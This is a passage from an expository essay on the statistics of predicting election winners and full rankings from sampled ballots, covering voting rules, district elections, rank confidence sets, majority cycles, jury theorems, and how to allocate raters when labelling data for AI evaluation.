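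Applying a different rule to a sample of ballots sometimes predicts a rule's winner better than applying the same rule. The researchers also generated artificial elections with 100 voters and five states. In one type, voters and states were points in a cube. With samples of five ballots, the single transferable vote picked its own full-election winner 48% of the time, while the Borda count picked that same winner 56% of the time. With 50 ballots, the single transferable vote did better, at 78% to Borda's 75%. This is probably because Borda uses every position on each ballot, so luck affects it less when there are few ballots. With more ballots, luck matters less for both rules, but Borda still sometimes has a different winner from the single transferable vote.

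The study is better evidence about which rule to apply to a sample than about how many ballots to collect, because its sample sizes are percentages. A 5% sample is seven ballots in the smallest election but 1,970 in the largest. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, Rosenman and Liang (2026) instead used fixed numbers of ballots from two close elections.

One of the elections Rosenman and Liang sampled was Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, which had about 190,000 voters. Nick Begich was eliminated first, with 28% of first choices to Sarah Palin's 31%, and Mary Peltola then beat Palin by about three points. Yet in head-to-head comparisons, a majority preferred Begich to each of them. Rosenman and Liang drew 500,000 random samples at each of many sizes between 10 and 1,000 ballots. In samples of fewer than about 50 ballots, Begich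 won most often. Palin won about 25% of samples of 10 or 20 ballots but 28% of samples of 150 or 200, so larger samples at first made one of the wrong results more likely.

Neither result is possible in an unbiased poll of a two-candidate race, but both happen here because the winner depends on two narrow margins. A small sample often puts Begich ahead of Palin in first choices, which eliminates Palin, and Begich then usually beats Peltola. Getting both margins right with 95% confidence would take between 3,000 and 4,000 ballots, by the normal approximation.

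The other election was New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, which had 13 candidates and almost a million ballots. Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 0.8 points in the last round. Rosenman and Liang drew samples of 1,354 ballots, the size of a poll taken just before the election. Adams won in 68% of the samples, and Garcia won in nearly all the rest. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about 42,000 ballots, even if no one else had run.

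The New York samples also suggest why the theoretical bound for the single transferable vote is so large. A method that guarantees accuracy for every possible margin uses most of its ballots on margins that don't matter. According to Rosenman and Liang's formula, the winner can depend on 5 margins with three candidates, 49 with five and 45,057 with thirteen. But in the samples, the order in which minor candidates were eliminated varied widely and made almost no difference to who won. Every simulated poll of more than about 400 ballots identified the same final four.

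The same thing happened in Alaska when Rosenman and Liang tried to estimate all five margins at once. In 97% of simulated polls of 1,400 ballots, the 95% confidence region was compatible with a win for any of the three candidates. They recommend estimating each candidate's chance of winning directly, by generating many electorates consistent with the poll and counting how often each candidate wins. For the real New York poll, this gave Adams a 56% chance of winning and Garcia 43%.

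### Estimating the margin from a sample

These sample sizes all depend on the margin, which we usually don't know. For the Borda count and other rules that give points for positions, Dey and Narahari estimate it from the sampled scores. The margin lies between g/2 and g, so an estimate of two-thirds of g is never off by more than a third of the true margin. Sampling adds a further error that stays below ε with probability 1 − δ if we collect (12/ε²) ln(2m/δ) ballots. For plurality, the margin is exactly half the gap between the top two shares, and the number of ballots is (12/ε²) ln(2/δ), or about 4,430 to find the margin to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. The constant 12 is larger than necessary, and a real survey would need far fewer ballots.

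Computing the exact margin is NP-hard for Copeland and maximin, so no known method is fast on every large election, even when all the ballots are available. Dey and Narahari's sampling methods avoid this difficulty by only approximating the margin. The approximation is as good for maximin as for Borda, but it is much looser for Copeland, where the possible error approaches the size of the margin itself as the number of states grows.

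If we only want the winner, we can adjust the sample as we go, as da Silveira and Smid did with two states. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (De, Kar and Sanyal, 2026) describes a version for plurality that repeatedly doubles the precision of the estimated shares until the gap between the top two is large compared with the estimation error. Not knowing ε in advance multiplies the number of ballots needed by only about log(1/ε).

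### Counting by districts

In many elections, each district elects a winner, and the party that wins the most districts wins overall. Polling a random sample of the whole country can then give the wrong winner with high statistical confidence. Consider two elections between parties A and B, with districts of equal size.

- A wins 52% of the districts with 75% of the vote in each, and B wins the others unanimously.
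- A wins 55% of the districts with 60% of the vote in each, and B wins the others unanimously.

A wins both elections with less than 40% of all votes, so a national sample would show B ahead. The margin of victory in both is 0.5% of all ballots. In the first election, B could tie by taking 2% of the districts from A, which would require changing 25% of the votes in each. In the second, B would have to take 5% of the districts, changing 10% of the votes in each.

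The two elections need different surveys. In the first, a few interviews show who is ahead in a district, but we must visit many districts to see that A has 52% of them. In the second, we need fewer districts but more interviews in each. Dey and colleagues (2022) studied pollsters who fix both numbers in advance and so must allow for both kinds of election. They showed that such a pollster needs on the order of 1/ε² districts and 1/ε² interviews in each, or 1/ε⁴ interviews in total. These results describe how the number of interviews grows as the margin shrinks, but they are no use for planning a survey, because the constants in the proof give more than 18 billion interviews for a margin of 10% and 95% confidence.

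De and colleagues have since reduced the number of ballots needed from about 1/ε⁴, which resulted from fixing the sampling plan in advance, to about 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. They proved that the two difficulties cannot both be at their worst in the same election. With two parties and equal districts, there is always some number α such that the winner takes at least a share ½ + α of the districts with a margin of roughly ε/α in each. If we knew α, we could sample about 1/α² districts and (α/ε)² people in each, for a total of about 1/ε² whatever α is. Since we don't, the method tries a series of values, each double the last, and discards any that doesn't produce a clear winner. An extended version handles districts of very different sizes and any number of parties.

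Even so, district elections are often hard to predict, because ε is roughly the share of districts that must switch winners multiplied by the share of votes that must change in each. In the first example, A wins its districts by 50 points, but ε is only 0.005, so 1/ε² is 40,000.

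## Why does a complete ranking need more ballots than a winner?

Naming a winner only requires separating the top state from the others. A complete ranking must also put every other pair in the right order, so the closest pair determines the number of ballots needed. In the earlier example, 40% rank the states A, B, C, 35% rank them C, B, A and 25% rank them B, C, A. About 35 ballots were enough to identify B as the Borda winner with 95% confidence. B leads C by 0.15, but C leads A by only 0.075. The estimated gap between A and C also varies a lot from sample to sample, because three-quarters of the ballots put one of them first and the other last. Getting all three places right therefore takes about 390 ballots.

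### The smallest gap

The formula for the Borda winner, n = (2/g²) ln(2m/δ), also works for a complete ranking if g is the smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking instead of the winner's lead. Suppose the Borda scores are evenly spaced from 0.3 to 0.7. With 10 states, neighbours are 0.044 apart, and about 6,100 full ballots are enough for 95% confidence. With 100 states, they are 0.004 apart, and the number rises to about 1.02 million. The gaps are 11 times smaller, which multiplies the number of ballots by 121, and the logarithm adds 38%.

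These bounds, like those for the winner, are conservative. If the positions of neighbouring states vary from ballot to ballot about as much as they would in random rankings, the normal approximation gives about 740 ballots for 10 states and 114,000 for 100, still about a 150-fold increase.

Even spacing is also the best case for a ranking, because it makes the smallest gap as large as the range allows. Real scores bunch together. If ten scores fell at random between 0.3 and 0.7, the winner's lead would average 0.036 and the smallest gap 0.004. By the formula, it takes about 9,000 ballots to detect a lead of 0.036 and about 730,000 to detect a gap of 0.004.

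The complete order can be uncertain even when there are few candidates. In *Behavioural social choice*, Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues analysed eight presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, each with five candidates and around 20,000 voters. For each election, they resampled the ballots with replacement 10,000 times, keeping the original sample size, and counted how often the most common complete order appeared. When they treated unranked candidates as tied for last place, the most common Borda order appeared in at least 98% of samples in six of the elections. The most common order by pairwise majority reached 98% in only four, and in 1999 it appeared in about 60% of samples.

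### Rankings that a sample cannot predict

All these sample sizes assume that we know the smallest gap, or at least a lower limit for it. Micha and Shah dropped that assumption in *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?* They studied *positional scoring rules*, which give a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. These rules include plurality, the Borda count, and veto, which gives one point to every state except the one in last place.

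For every positional scoring rule except plurality and veto, some populations have a ranking that no sample of a given size can reproduce, whichever positional scoring rule is applied to the sample. This theorem requires at least seven states, or five for rules that give all the middle places the same points. Either the population size or the sample size must also be odd, and the other even. This is always true when exactly one ballot is missing, so for some populations, every sample that omits a single ballot fails to reproduce the ranking.

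The proof uses a population in which nearly everyone cancels out. With 101 voters and seven states, it looks like this:

- 50 people rank the states A, B, C, D, E, F, G.
- 50 people rank them in the reverse order, G, F, E, D, C, B, A.
- One person ranks them A, F, C, D, E, B, G.

1. The two groups of 50 give every state the same number of Borda points, so the last ballot decides the ranking. It puts A above G and F above B.
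2. Suppose a sample contains x ballots from the first group, y from the second and z copies of the last ballot, where z is 0 or 1. For A to finish above G, x + z must be greater than y.
3. For F to finish above B, y + z must be greater than x, because the first group ranks B above F.
4. Both conditions hold only if z = 1 and x = y. The sample then has 2x + 1 ballots, which is an odd number.

A sample with an even number of ballots therefore always fails. For example, if we leave out one ballot from the first group, A and G tie, and F takes first place under Borda. A sample of 99 ballots, an odd number, succeeds only if the two missing ballots come from opposite groups of 50, which happens slightly less than half the time. Parity explains why the accuracy is exactly zero, but the ranking would be fragile anyway because it depends on one person. For populations with an even number of voters,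 Micha and Shah use a similar argument with two deciding ballots.

Plurality and veto never have an accuracy of zero, but their worst cases are close to it. Suppose nine minor states have 0, 1, 2, ..., 8 first-place votes, and a tenth state has all the rest. To reproduce the plurality ranking, a sample must include all 36 ballots for the minor states. If we sample half the population, the chance of that is less than one in 68 billion. But if the population is large, a handful of ballots will be enough to identify the winner.

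Near-ties like these may be rare in practice, so Micha and Shah also simulated elections with 1,000 voters, five states and eight voting rules. When voters' rankings clustered around a shared order (the Mallows model), a sample of 3% of the ballots predicted the complete ranking with at least 98% accuracy under most rules. When every ranking was equally likely, a 3% sample gave at most 4% accuracy under any rule, compared with 0.8% for guessing one of the 120 possible orders. Even half of the ballots predicted the Borda ranking only 8% of the time, because random rankings leave the states nearly tied.

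The clustered elections also show why it helps to ask voters for more than their first choice. With 50 ballots, the plurality count predicted the population's plurality ranking only 40% of the time, while the Borda count predicted that same ranking 99.6% of the time. In this model, only about 2.5% and 0.8% of voters rank the bottom two states first, so 50 ballots often contain too few first-place votes to separate them, but the Borda count can also use the lower places on every ballot.

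These negative results are compatible with the modest sample sizes for finding a winner. Bhattacharyya and Dey's sample size works for every population with at least a chosen margin. Micha and Shah set no minimum margin, so for a fixed sample size, the worst population could be as close to a tie as they liked. In the population of 101, A's Borda score is 0.01 above G's, and by the formula, separating them would take more than 100,000 ballots.

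The same problem can arise when only the winner is needed. Micha and Shah showed that, with at least four states and the same parity condition, no sample can identify the Borda winner of some populations using the Borda count. When a population has no ties, however, a large enough sample will recover its complete ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues proved that the sample's order converges to the population's under any scoring rule, but their theorem doesn't give the number of ballots needed.

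### Ranges and tiers

When the data cannot support a complete ranking, we can report the range of ranks each state might have. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, call this range a *confidence set* for the state's rank.

1. Estimate the difference between the state's score and each other state's score, and put an interval around each difference. Make the intervals wide enough that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true values.
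2. Count the states that are clearly higher and those that are clearly lower. A difference is clear if its interval lies entirely on one side of zero.
3. If a states are clearly higher and b are clearly lower, the rank lies between a + 1 and m − b.

They illustrated the method with five areas of the United States, ranked by the chances that children have of moving up the income distribution.

| Area | Estimated mobility | Possible ranks, 95% confidence |
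|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 4 to 5 |

Linton is clearly above Trenton and Albany is clearly below it, so Trenton could be second, third or fourth. Jordan could be anywhere from second to fifth because its estimate is much less precise than the others.

We can turn these comparisons into *tiers* by drawing a line only where every state above it is clearly ahead of every state below it. In this example, Linton gets its own tier and the other four areas share one. Gordon and Trenton are clearly ahead of Albany, but Jordan is neither clearly ahead of Albany nor clearly behind Gordon and Trenton, so we cannot draw a second line. Tiers are easy to read but can hide clear differences between areas, so it helps to publish the ranges as well.

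The ranges can become too wide to be useful when the list is long. Among the 50 most populous areas, Mogstad and colleagues could say with 95% confidence that the top 17 were all among the 20 areas with the highest estimates. When they ranked all 741 areas, they could not rule out that the area in 734th place belonged in the top 247.

*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) adapts the same approach to surveys in which each person names one choice, as on a ballot. To compare two parties, the method uses only the respondents who chose one of the two and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. It then makes the test stricter to account for the number of comparisons. The stated confidence level holds at every sample size, even for parties with almost no support.

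In one application of the method, 234 people in Greater Melbourne said which party they usually supported. Their responses fell into seven categories, including "No party" and "No answer". "No party" was third with 18% and the Greens were fourth with 9%, and the method gave each of them a single possible rank at 95% confidence. The order at the top was less certain because Labor led the second-placed category by only 37% to 32%, or about 87 people to 75. The last two categories had only about three supporters between them, two in one and one in the other, and each could have been fifth, sixth or seventh. A survey of 234 people can therefore determine the middle ranks but leave the top and bottom ones uncertain, if the large gaps are in the middle.

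The 95% confidence for each of those ranks applies only to that category. If we want 95% confidence that every range on the list is right, the ranges have to be at least as wide and are usually wider.

A simpler method is to resample the ballots many times, rank the states each time, and report the range that covers 95% of the ranks. This can give ranges that are too narrow when states are nearly tied. If several states are equally popular, one finishes first in the survey by chance, and resampling the same ballots favors it again. In simulations based on the Melbourne data, Bazylik and colleagues found that nominal 95% ranges sometimes contained the true rank only 60% of the time. A valid method gives wide ranges for near-ties, and more data may not narrow them. When all seven categories had equal support, doubling the sample made almost no difference.

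### Tolerating near-ties

We can publish a complete ranking instead of ranges if we accept mistakes between states that are almost equal. For Borda scores, we replace g in the formula with the largest difference we are willing to ignore. With 100 states, about 6,600 ballots are enough to correctly order every pair that differs by at least 0.05, with 95% confidence. Ordering every pair correctly took 1.02 million ballots when the scores were evenly spaced from 0.3 to 0.7. With those scores, the smaller sample could only swap states that are at most 12 places apart.

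Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, studied this kind of tolerance in a model where each state has a numerical utility and people's rankings reflect the utilities plus random noise. A ranking is *ε-accurate* if it misorders only states whose utilities differ by less than ε. If people give full rankings and the variance of the noise is at most V, the number of rankings needed grows as V/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. This number does not depend on the smallest gap between utilities, so two nearly identical states no longer increase it.

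If people name only their top choice, the number of ballots needed grows as V/(P_min ε²), where P_min is the probability that the least popular state comes first. If that probability is 1%, this is 100 times the figure for full rankings. A top choice reveals the order of two states only when one of them comes first, and unpopular states rarely do. Alovisetti and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this growth rate or the one for full rankings in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

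The saving depends on what counts as a near-tie. An earlier criterion by Saha and Gopalan measured closeness on a scale proportional to each state's chance of coming first. On that scale, states with chances of 0.1% and 0.01% are almost equal, so misordering them hardly matters, and states that rarely come first add less to the number of ballots needed. The same states may be far apart on the utility scale, which suits someone who will use the whole list rather than only the popular states. Both criteria assume that everyone shares the same underlying utilities and that disagreement is noise, which is a strong assumption for political or moral questions.

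### Majority cycles

A wider tolerance doesn't help if the population's majority preferences don't form a ranking. Suppose that of every 100 people, 35 rank the states A, B, C, 33 rank them B, C, A, and 32 rank them C, A, B. Then 67 prefer A to B, 68 prefer B to C, and 65 prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, and none of them is narrow.

Collecting more ballots only makes the cycle more likely to appear. With an odd number of ballots, a sample from this population shows the cycle unless one of the three groups makes up more than half of the sample. The cycle appears in 87% of samples of 25 people and about 99.9% of samples of 101. The Borda count produces a ranking here, with A at 0.51, B at 0.505 and C at 0.485. But confirming that A is ahead of B would take about 54,000 ballots, and 65% of people would still prefer C, which ranks last, to A, which ranks first.

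A sample can also contain a cycle that the population does not have. If all six rankings of three states are equally common, every pair is tied, and about 9% of large samples contain a cycle, however many people we ask. Theorists often used this population to estimate how common cycles are, and concluded that they should be frequent. *Behavioral Social Choice*, by Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, showed that this conclusion depends on the exact ties. When a population has neither tied pairs nor a cycle, the chance of a cycle in the sample falls towards zero as the sample grows.

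Real electorates seem to be of that kind. The book finds no conclusive evidence of a majority cycle in survey data from three countries. *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners* (Regenwetter and Grofman, 1998) reconstructed possible rankings from approval ballots. Six of its seven data sets gave a consistent majority order, and the other allowed for cycles. The eight psychologists' elections also had no cycles, with confidence near 100%.

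The largest test so far, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), covers 253 national elections in 59 countries. It uses surveys, averaging about 1,730 respondents each, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings and looked for cycles that left no Condorcet winner. They found none in 212 parliamentary elections and one in 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. To see whether sampling error could have hidden cycles, they resampled each survey 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the samples had such a cycle. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

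Barbaro and Kurella also found four elections with a cycle below a Condorcet winner, so pairwise majority determines a winner in them but not a complete ranking.

This is strong evidence about national politics, but it may not carry over to other subjects. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that a few political divisions, such as left against right, shape most people's views of parties, which makes cycles unlikely. People's views of research projects or essays may have no such common structure. There may be exceptions even in politics, since Barbaro and Kurella cite earlier studies that found likely cycles in the 1994 Danish election and the 2016 American presidential election.

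The pairwise results in a sample are also enough to estimate how likely a particular majority order is. In their book, Regenwetter and colleagues use them to put upper and lower bounds on the probability of any order, or of a cycle. For example, suppose a survey implies a 99% chance that a majority prefers A to B, a 98% chance for B over C, and a 95% chance for A over C. The order A, B, C requires all three, so its probability is at most 95%. The chances of error are 1%, 2% and 5%, which add up to 8%, so its probability is at least 92%. This holds even if the three errors are related, as they usually are when the same people judge every pair.

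Such estimates depend on how we interpret incomplete ballots. In the psychologists' elections, many voters ranked only some of the candidates. One analysis treated the unranked candidates as tied for last place, and another assumed nothing about them. The two analyses gave different majority orders in three of the eight elections, though neither produced a cycle.

The book concludes that getting the majority order wrong is a far greater danger than a cycle. It gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election, in which people disputed whether Bush or Gore had won Florida, but nobody worried that Bush, Gore and Nader might form a cycle.

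## Does it matter whether disagreement is error or real difference?

Suppose 60 of 100 people choose A and 40 choose B. If A and B are bridge designs and the question is which can carry more weight, one design is stronger and the people who chose the other are mistaken. If A and B are sites for a park, perhaps nobody is mistaken and people just want different sites. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) describes these as two aims of voting: making an objectively correct decision and reaching a compromise among people's preferences. Many votes have both aims. For example, friends choosing a restaurant want somewhere good but have different tastes.

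The same ballots support different conclusions about the bridge and the park. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of picking the stronger bridge. The 40 votes for B cancel 40 of those for A, as in the odds calculation for two states, and the remaining 20 put the odds that A is stronger at (60/40)^20, or about 3,300 to 1. Overruling the 40 people who voted for B harms no one. For the park, the ballots show that about 60% of the population prefers A, with a standard error of five percentage points, and that choosing A will disappoint about 40%. If the split stays at 60 to 40, asking more people makes us surer that the minority is wrong about the bridge, but for the park it only gives a more precise estimate of the minority's size.

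### The jury theorem

Condorcet proved the basic result about votes as evidence in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability p, which is above one half. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

If each voter has a probability p of 0.6 of being right, a majority vote among 17 people is right more than 80% of the time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*. The same accuracy takes 71 voters if p is 0.55 and 1,771 if it is 0.51. The calculation is the same as for the head count between two states, with p − ½ as the lead.

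The weak point is the assumption that voters err independently. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still have read the same misleading report. Suppose the evidence they share is good 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time, and each voter is right with probability 0.65 when it is good and 0.4 when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall. But the majority of a very large group is right whenever the evidence is good and wrong whenever it is misleading, so it is right 80% of the time. A million of these voters are therefore no more reliable than 17 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time.

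One fix is to assume independence only among voters who face the same evidence. The majority then becomes infallible as the group grows only if voters are more often right than wrong even when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) concludes that these two assumptions are almost never justified together. It defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but that a group of any size can still be wrong.

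The theorem also requires that a correct answer exist. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. If the park is purely a matter of taste, p has no meaning, and a large majority for one site is not evidence that the minority has made a mistake.

### Voting as estimation

Condorcet tried to extend his argument to three or more states, and Peyton Young worked out the modern version in 1988. Young's version treats a voting rule as a statistical method for estimating a true ranking from imperfect ballots. The usual description of the errors is the *Mallows model*, which generates each ballot as follows.

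1. There is a true ranking of the m states.
2. The voter compares every pair of states and gets each comparison right with probability p, which is above one half.
3. If the answers form a cycle, the voter discards them all and starts again. Otherwise they form a ranking, which is the ballot.

The chance of a particular ballot is proportional to φ^d, where φ = (1 − p)/p and d is the number of pairs that the ballot orders differently from the true ranking. The chance of a whole set of ballots is the product of their individual chances, so the exponents add. Since φ is less than one, the ranking most likely to have produced the ballots is the one with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with them, which is the ranking chosen under the *Kemeny rule*.

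The choice between the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner now has a statistical answer. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, Procaccia, Reddi and Shah summarise Young's findings: the Kemeny ranking is always the most likely true ranking, but when voters are barely better than chance, the Borda winner is the alternative most likely to be best. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. Let p be the probability that a voter ranks a pair of alternatives correctly. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, B is more likely than A to be best only when p is below about 0.515. The ballots fit the model best when p is about two-thirds, and A is then twice as likely as B to be best.

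That answer depends on the assumption that people disagree by mistake, which ballots can sometimes contradict. In the Mallows model, the true ranking should be the most common ballot and its exact reverse the least common. In the earlier example of 100 people, the most common ballot is A, B, C, cast by 40 people, but 35 people rank the states in exactly the reverse order. Independent errors around one ranking would not produce two large groups with opposite rankings. The Kemeny rule still gives B, C, A, but that result is better described as a compromise than as an estimate of the truth. With only two states, the ballots can't provide this check, because a 60 to 40 split fits error and real difference equally well.

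### Which rules recover a true ranking

If there is a true ranking, we can judge voting rules by how many ballots they need to find it. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, did this for the Mallows model. They proved that no rule needs fewer ballots than Kemeny. They also showed that the number of ballots needed grows only as the logarithm of m for every rule that returns the pairwise majority ranking whenever the majorities form one. This family includes both Kemeny and Copeland, which is useful because the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard to compute, while Copeland only requires counting pairwise wins.

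The argument uses Hoeffding's inequality again. Two neighbours in the true ranking appear in the right order on a share p of ballots, and states further apart do at least as well. The majority of n ballots is therefore wrong about a given pair with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). Adding this up over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs and setting the total equal to δ gives

n = ln(m(m − 1)/(2δ)) / (2(p − ½)²).

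Under any rule, the number of ballots needed grows at least logarithmically with the number of states, m. Swapping two neighbours in the true ranking changes the probability of any ballot by a factor of at most 1/φ, and there are m − 1 such swaps to rule out. With p = 0.6 and 95% confidence, every rule therefore needs at least 13 ballots for 10 states and 25 for 1,000.

Plurality does far worse because few voters put the lowest states first, as in Micha and Shah's simulations. Each state in the true ranking is only φ times as likely to come first on a ballot as the state above it. The table compares the two for p = 0.6 and 95% confidence. The plurality column uses the normal approximation and counts only the ballots needed to put the bottom two states in order.

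| States | Pairwise majority, whole ranking | Plurality, bottom two states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 341 | about 2,900 |
| 20 | 413 | about 170,000 |
| 30 | 454 | about 10 million |

With 30 states, only one ballot in about 150,000 puts either of the bottom two first. This makes it hard to rank all the states by plurality, but about 120 ballots are enough to identify the best state when there are 10.

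Approval ballots can fail in the same way. If everyone must approve exactly k states, a ballot separates two neighbouring states only when one is approved and the other is not, which is rare for states far from the cut-off. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* proves that the number of ballots needed grows exponentially with m for every fixed k. For the Borda count, however, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that a number of ballots growing as m² log m is enough.

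These results look much better than the earlier ones for complete rankings, where 100 evenly spaced Borda scores required about a million ballots. The Mallows model avoids such numbers by assuming that no pair is close to a tie. With p = 0.6, at least 60% of voters order every pair correctly, however many states there are. Real preferences may include near-ties, so we can safely plan around the logarithm only if we have reason to believe both that a true ranking exists and that people can tell neighbouring states apart. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers fit to feedback on AI responses, also assumes a single shared ranking, but it allows two states to have nearly equal scores.

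### Asking the same people again

People can also be unsure of what they want, even when there is no correct answer. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah give the example of William Henry Harrison's presidential campaign, whose manager, Nicholas Biddle, advised him to "say nothing" and "promise nothing" about his principles. They represent each voter by a set of probabilities instead of a fixed ranking, and look for the group ranking with the fewest expected disagreements. Finding it requires only each voter's chance of preferring x to y, for every pair. Asking a random sample of voters about each pair is enough to get close to the best ranking, and the sample size doesn't depend on the population size.

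This description covers both explanations of a 60 to 40 split. Let p now be one person's chance of choosing A each time we ask. If everyone has the same p, people differ only by chance. If some people have a p near one and others near zero, they really want different things. When n randomly chosen people each answer k times, and their answers vary independently around their own p, the variance of the average answer is

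Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk).

Var(p) measures how much people differ from each other. E[p(1 − p)], the population average of p(1 − p), measures how inconsistent individuals are. Asking more people shrinks both terms, but repeating the question to the same people shrinks only the second, because we learn nothing from their extra answers about the people we did not ask.

Suppose 60% of people favour A, 40% favour B, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. Then p is 0.9 for A's supporters and 0.1 for B's, Var(p) is 0.154, and the inconsistency term is 0.09. On average, 58% of answers favour A, so the table compares this population with one in which everyone has a 58% chance of choosing A.

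| Survey | Standard error, two camps | Standard error, everyone the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people asked once | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 100 people asked ten times | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 people asked once | 0.016 | 0.016 |

If people are interchangeable, 1,000 answers are equally useful whether they come from 100 people or 1,000, but when people fall into groups with different views, getting ten answers from each of 100 people is barely better than getting one from each.

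We can tell which population we have by asking each person the same question twice. Asking once isn't enough, because 58% of answers favor A in both populations. In the population with two camps, 82% of people give the same answer both times, against 51% in the population where everyone is the same. A pilot survey of 100 people would easily detect that difference, as long as they don't just repeat their first answer from memory.

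Repeats also help correct the measured share. Random slips pull it towards one half, here from 60% to 58%, because more people slip out of the larger camp than into it. The lead over one half shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, which raises Hoeffding's sample size for 95% confidence from 150 people to 235. Asking more people once each only makes us more certain of the 58%. But if 18% of people change their answer when asked again, we can infer a slip rate of 10% and recover the true share as (0.58 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20), or 60%.

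This correction assumes that both camps slip equally often. If A's supporters slipped 30% of the time and B's only 5%, A would receive 44% of single answers and appear to lose. Taking each person's majority answer out of nine would raise A's share to 54%. The correction also assumes that changed answers are slips. If people change their answers because they are torn between A and B, then 58% is already the correct average chance of choosing A, and Procaccia and Shah's method uses that average.

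Consistent disagreement can come from a mistake or from a real difference in judgment. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) separates label noise, where a rater's answer doesn't match their own judgment, from systematic differences in how raters interpret the criteria. For example, liberal and conservative raters may judge the tone of a political text by different but consistent standards. Repeating questions can separate noise from stable differences, but someone who misread the instructions may also give the same wrong answer every time. To tell a stable mistake from a stable preference, we need evidence beyond the answers, such as a laboratory test or people's reasons.

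In *Hidden Consensus*, a small study from Malaysia, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants to judge AI responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most of its judges accepted. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence of several valid points of view. But 65% of the individual judgments were "acceptable", and if each judgment had been made independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had the same result. We therefore cannot tell from the count whether the disagreement is real difference or noise. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some of the discarded responses made sense from a particular local or cultural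 viewpoint.

### The value of a repeated answer

Answers from the same person tend to agree, so they carry less information than the same number of answers from different people. Statisticians call this *clustering*. In the population with two camps, 1,000 answers from 100 people carry about as much information as 150 answers from separate people. An analyst who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.016 instead of 0.040. Even unlimited answers from those 100 people would carry no more information than about 159 answers from separate people.

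Repeating a question can still be worthwhile if recruiting people is expensive. If recruiting one person costs R times as much as collecting one answer, the cheapest way to reach a given standard error is to ask each person about √(R × E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)) times. With the two camps and R = 20, this is three or four times, which costs about 17% less than asking everyone once. If an extra person costs no more than an extra answer, we should ask each person once. This calculation doesn't apply to extra questions about different pairs of states, because those answers add new information about each person's ranking.

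### More items or more raters

The same choice arises when people rate many separate items, such as comments or chatbot conversations. A budget of 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 items with one rater each, or 50 items with 20 raters each. Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks* that AI researchers have usually settled for one to five raters per item.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations based on real ratings to find the best division. One simulated model answered with the same probabilities as the human raters, and the other mixed those probabilities with 30% random noise. The researchers looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could detect, at the 5% significance level, that the first model was better. They compared models either by how often their majority answer matched the human majority, or by how closely the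 full spread of their answers matched that of the human answers.

| Ratings data | Comparing majority answers | Comparing the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

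The best number of raters per item depends on whether disagreement is treated as error or as real difference. If only the majority label matters, rating a new item usually helps more than rating the same item again. If the spread of opinion matters, one rating per item is almost useless, because an item that divides people 60 to 40 looks unanimous. With ten ratings, the standard error for that split is 15 percentage points, and with 100 it is five.

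I would treat the largest numbers of raters with some caution, because at 120 ratings per comment, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight comments. That can be enough in a simulation where the worse model is equally noisy on every comment, but a real model may fail only on certain subjects, which eight comments could easily miss. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

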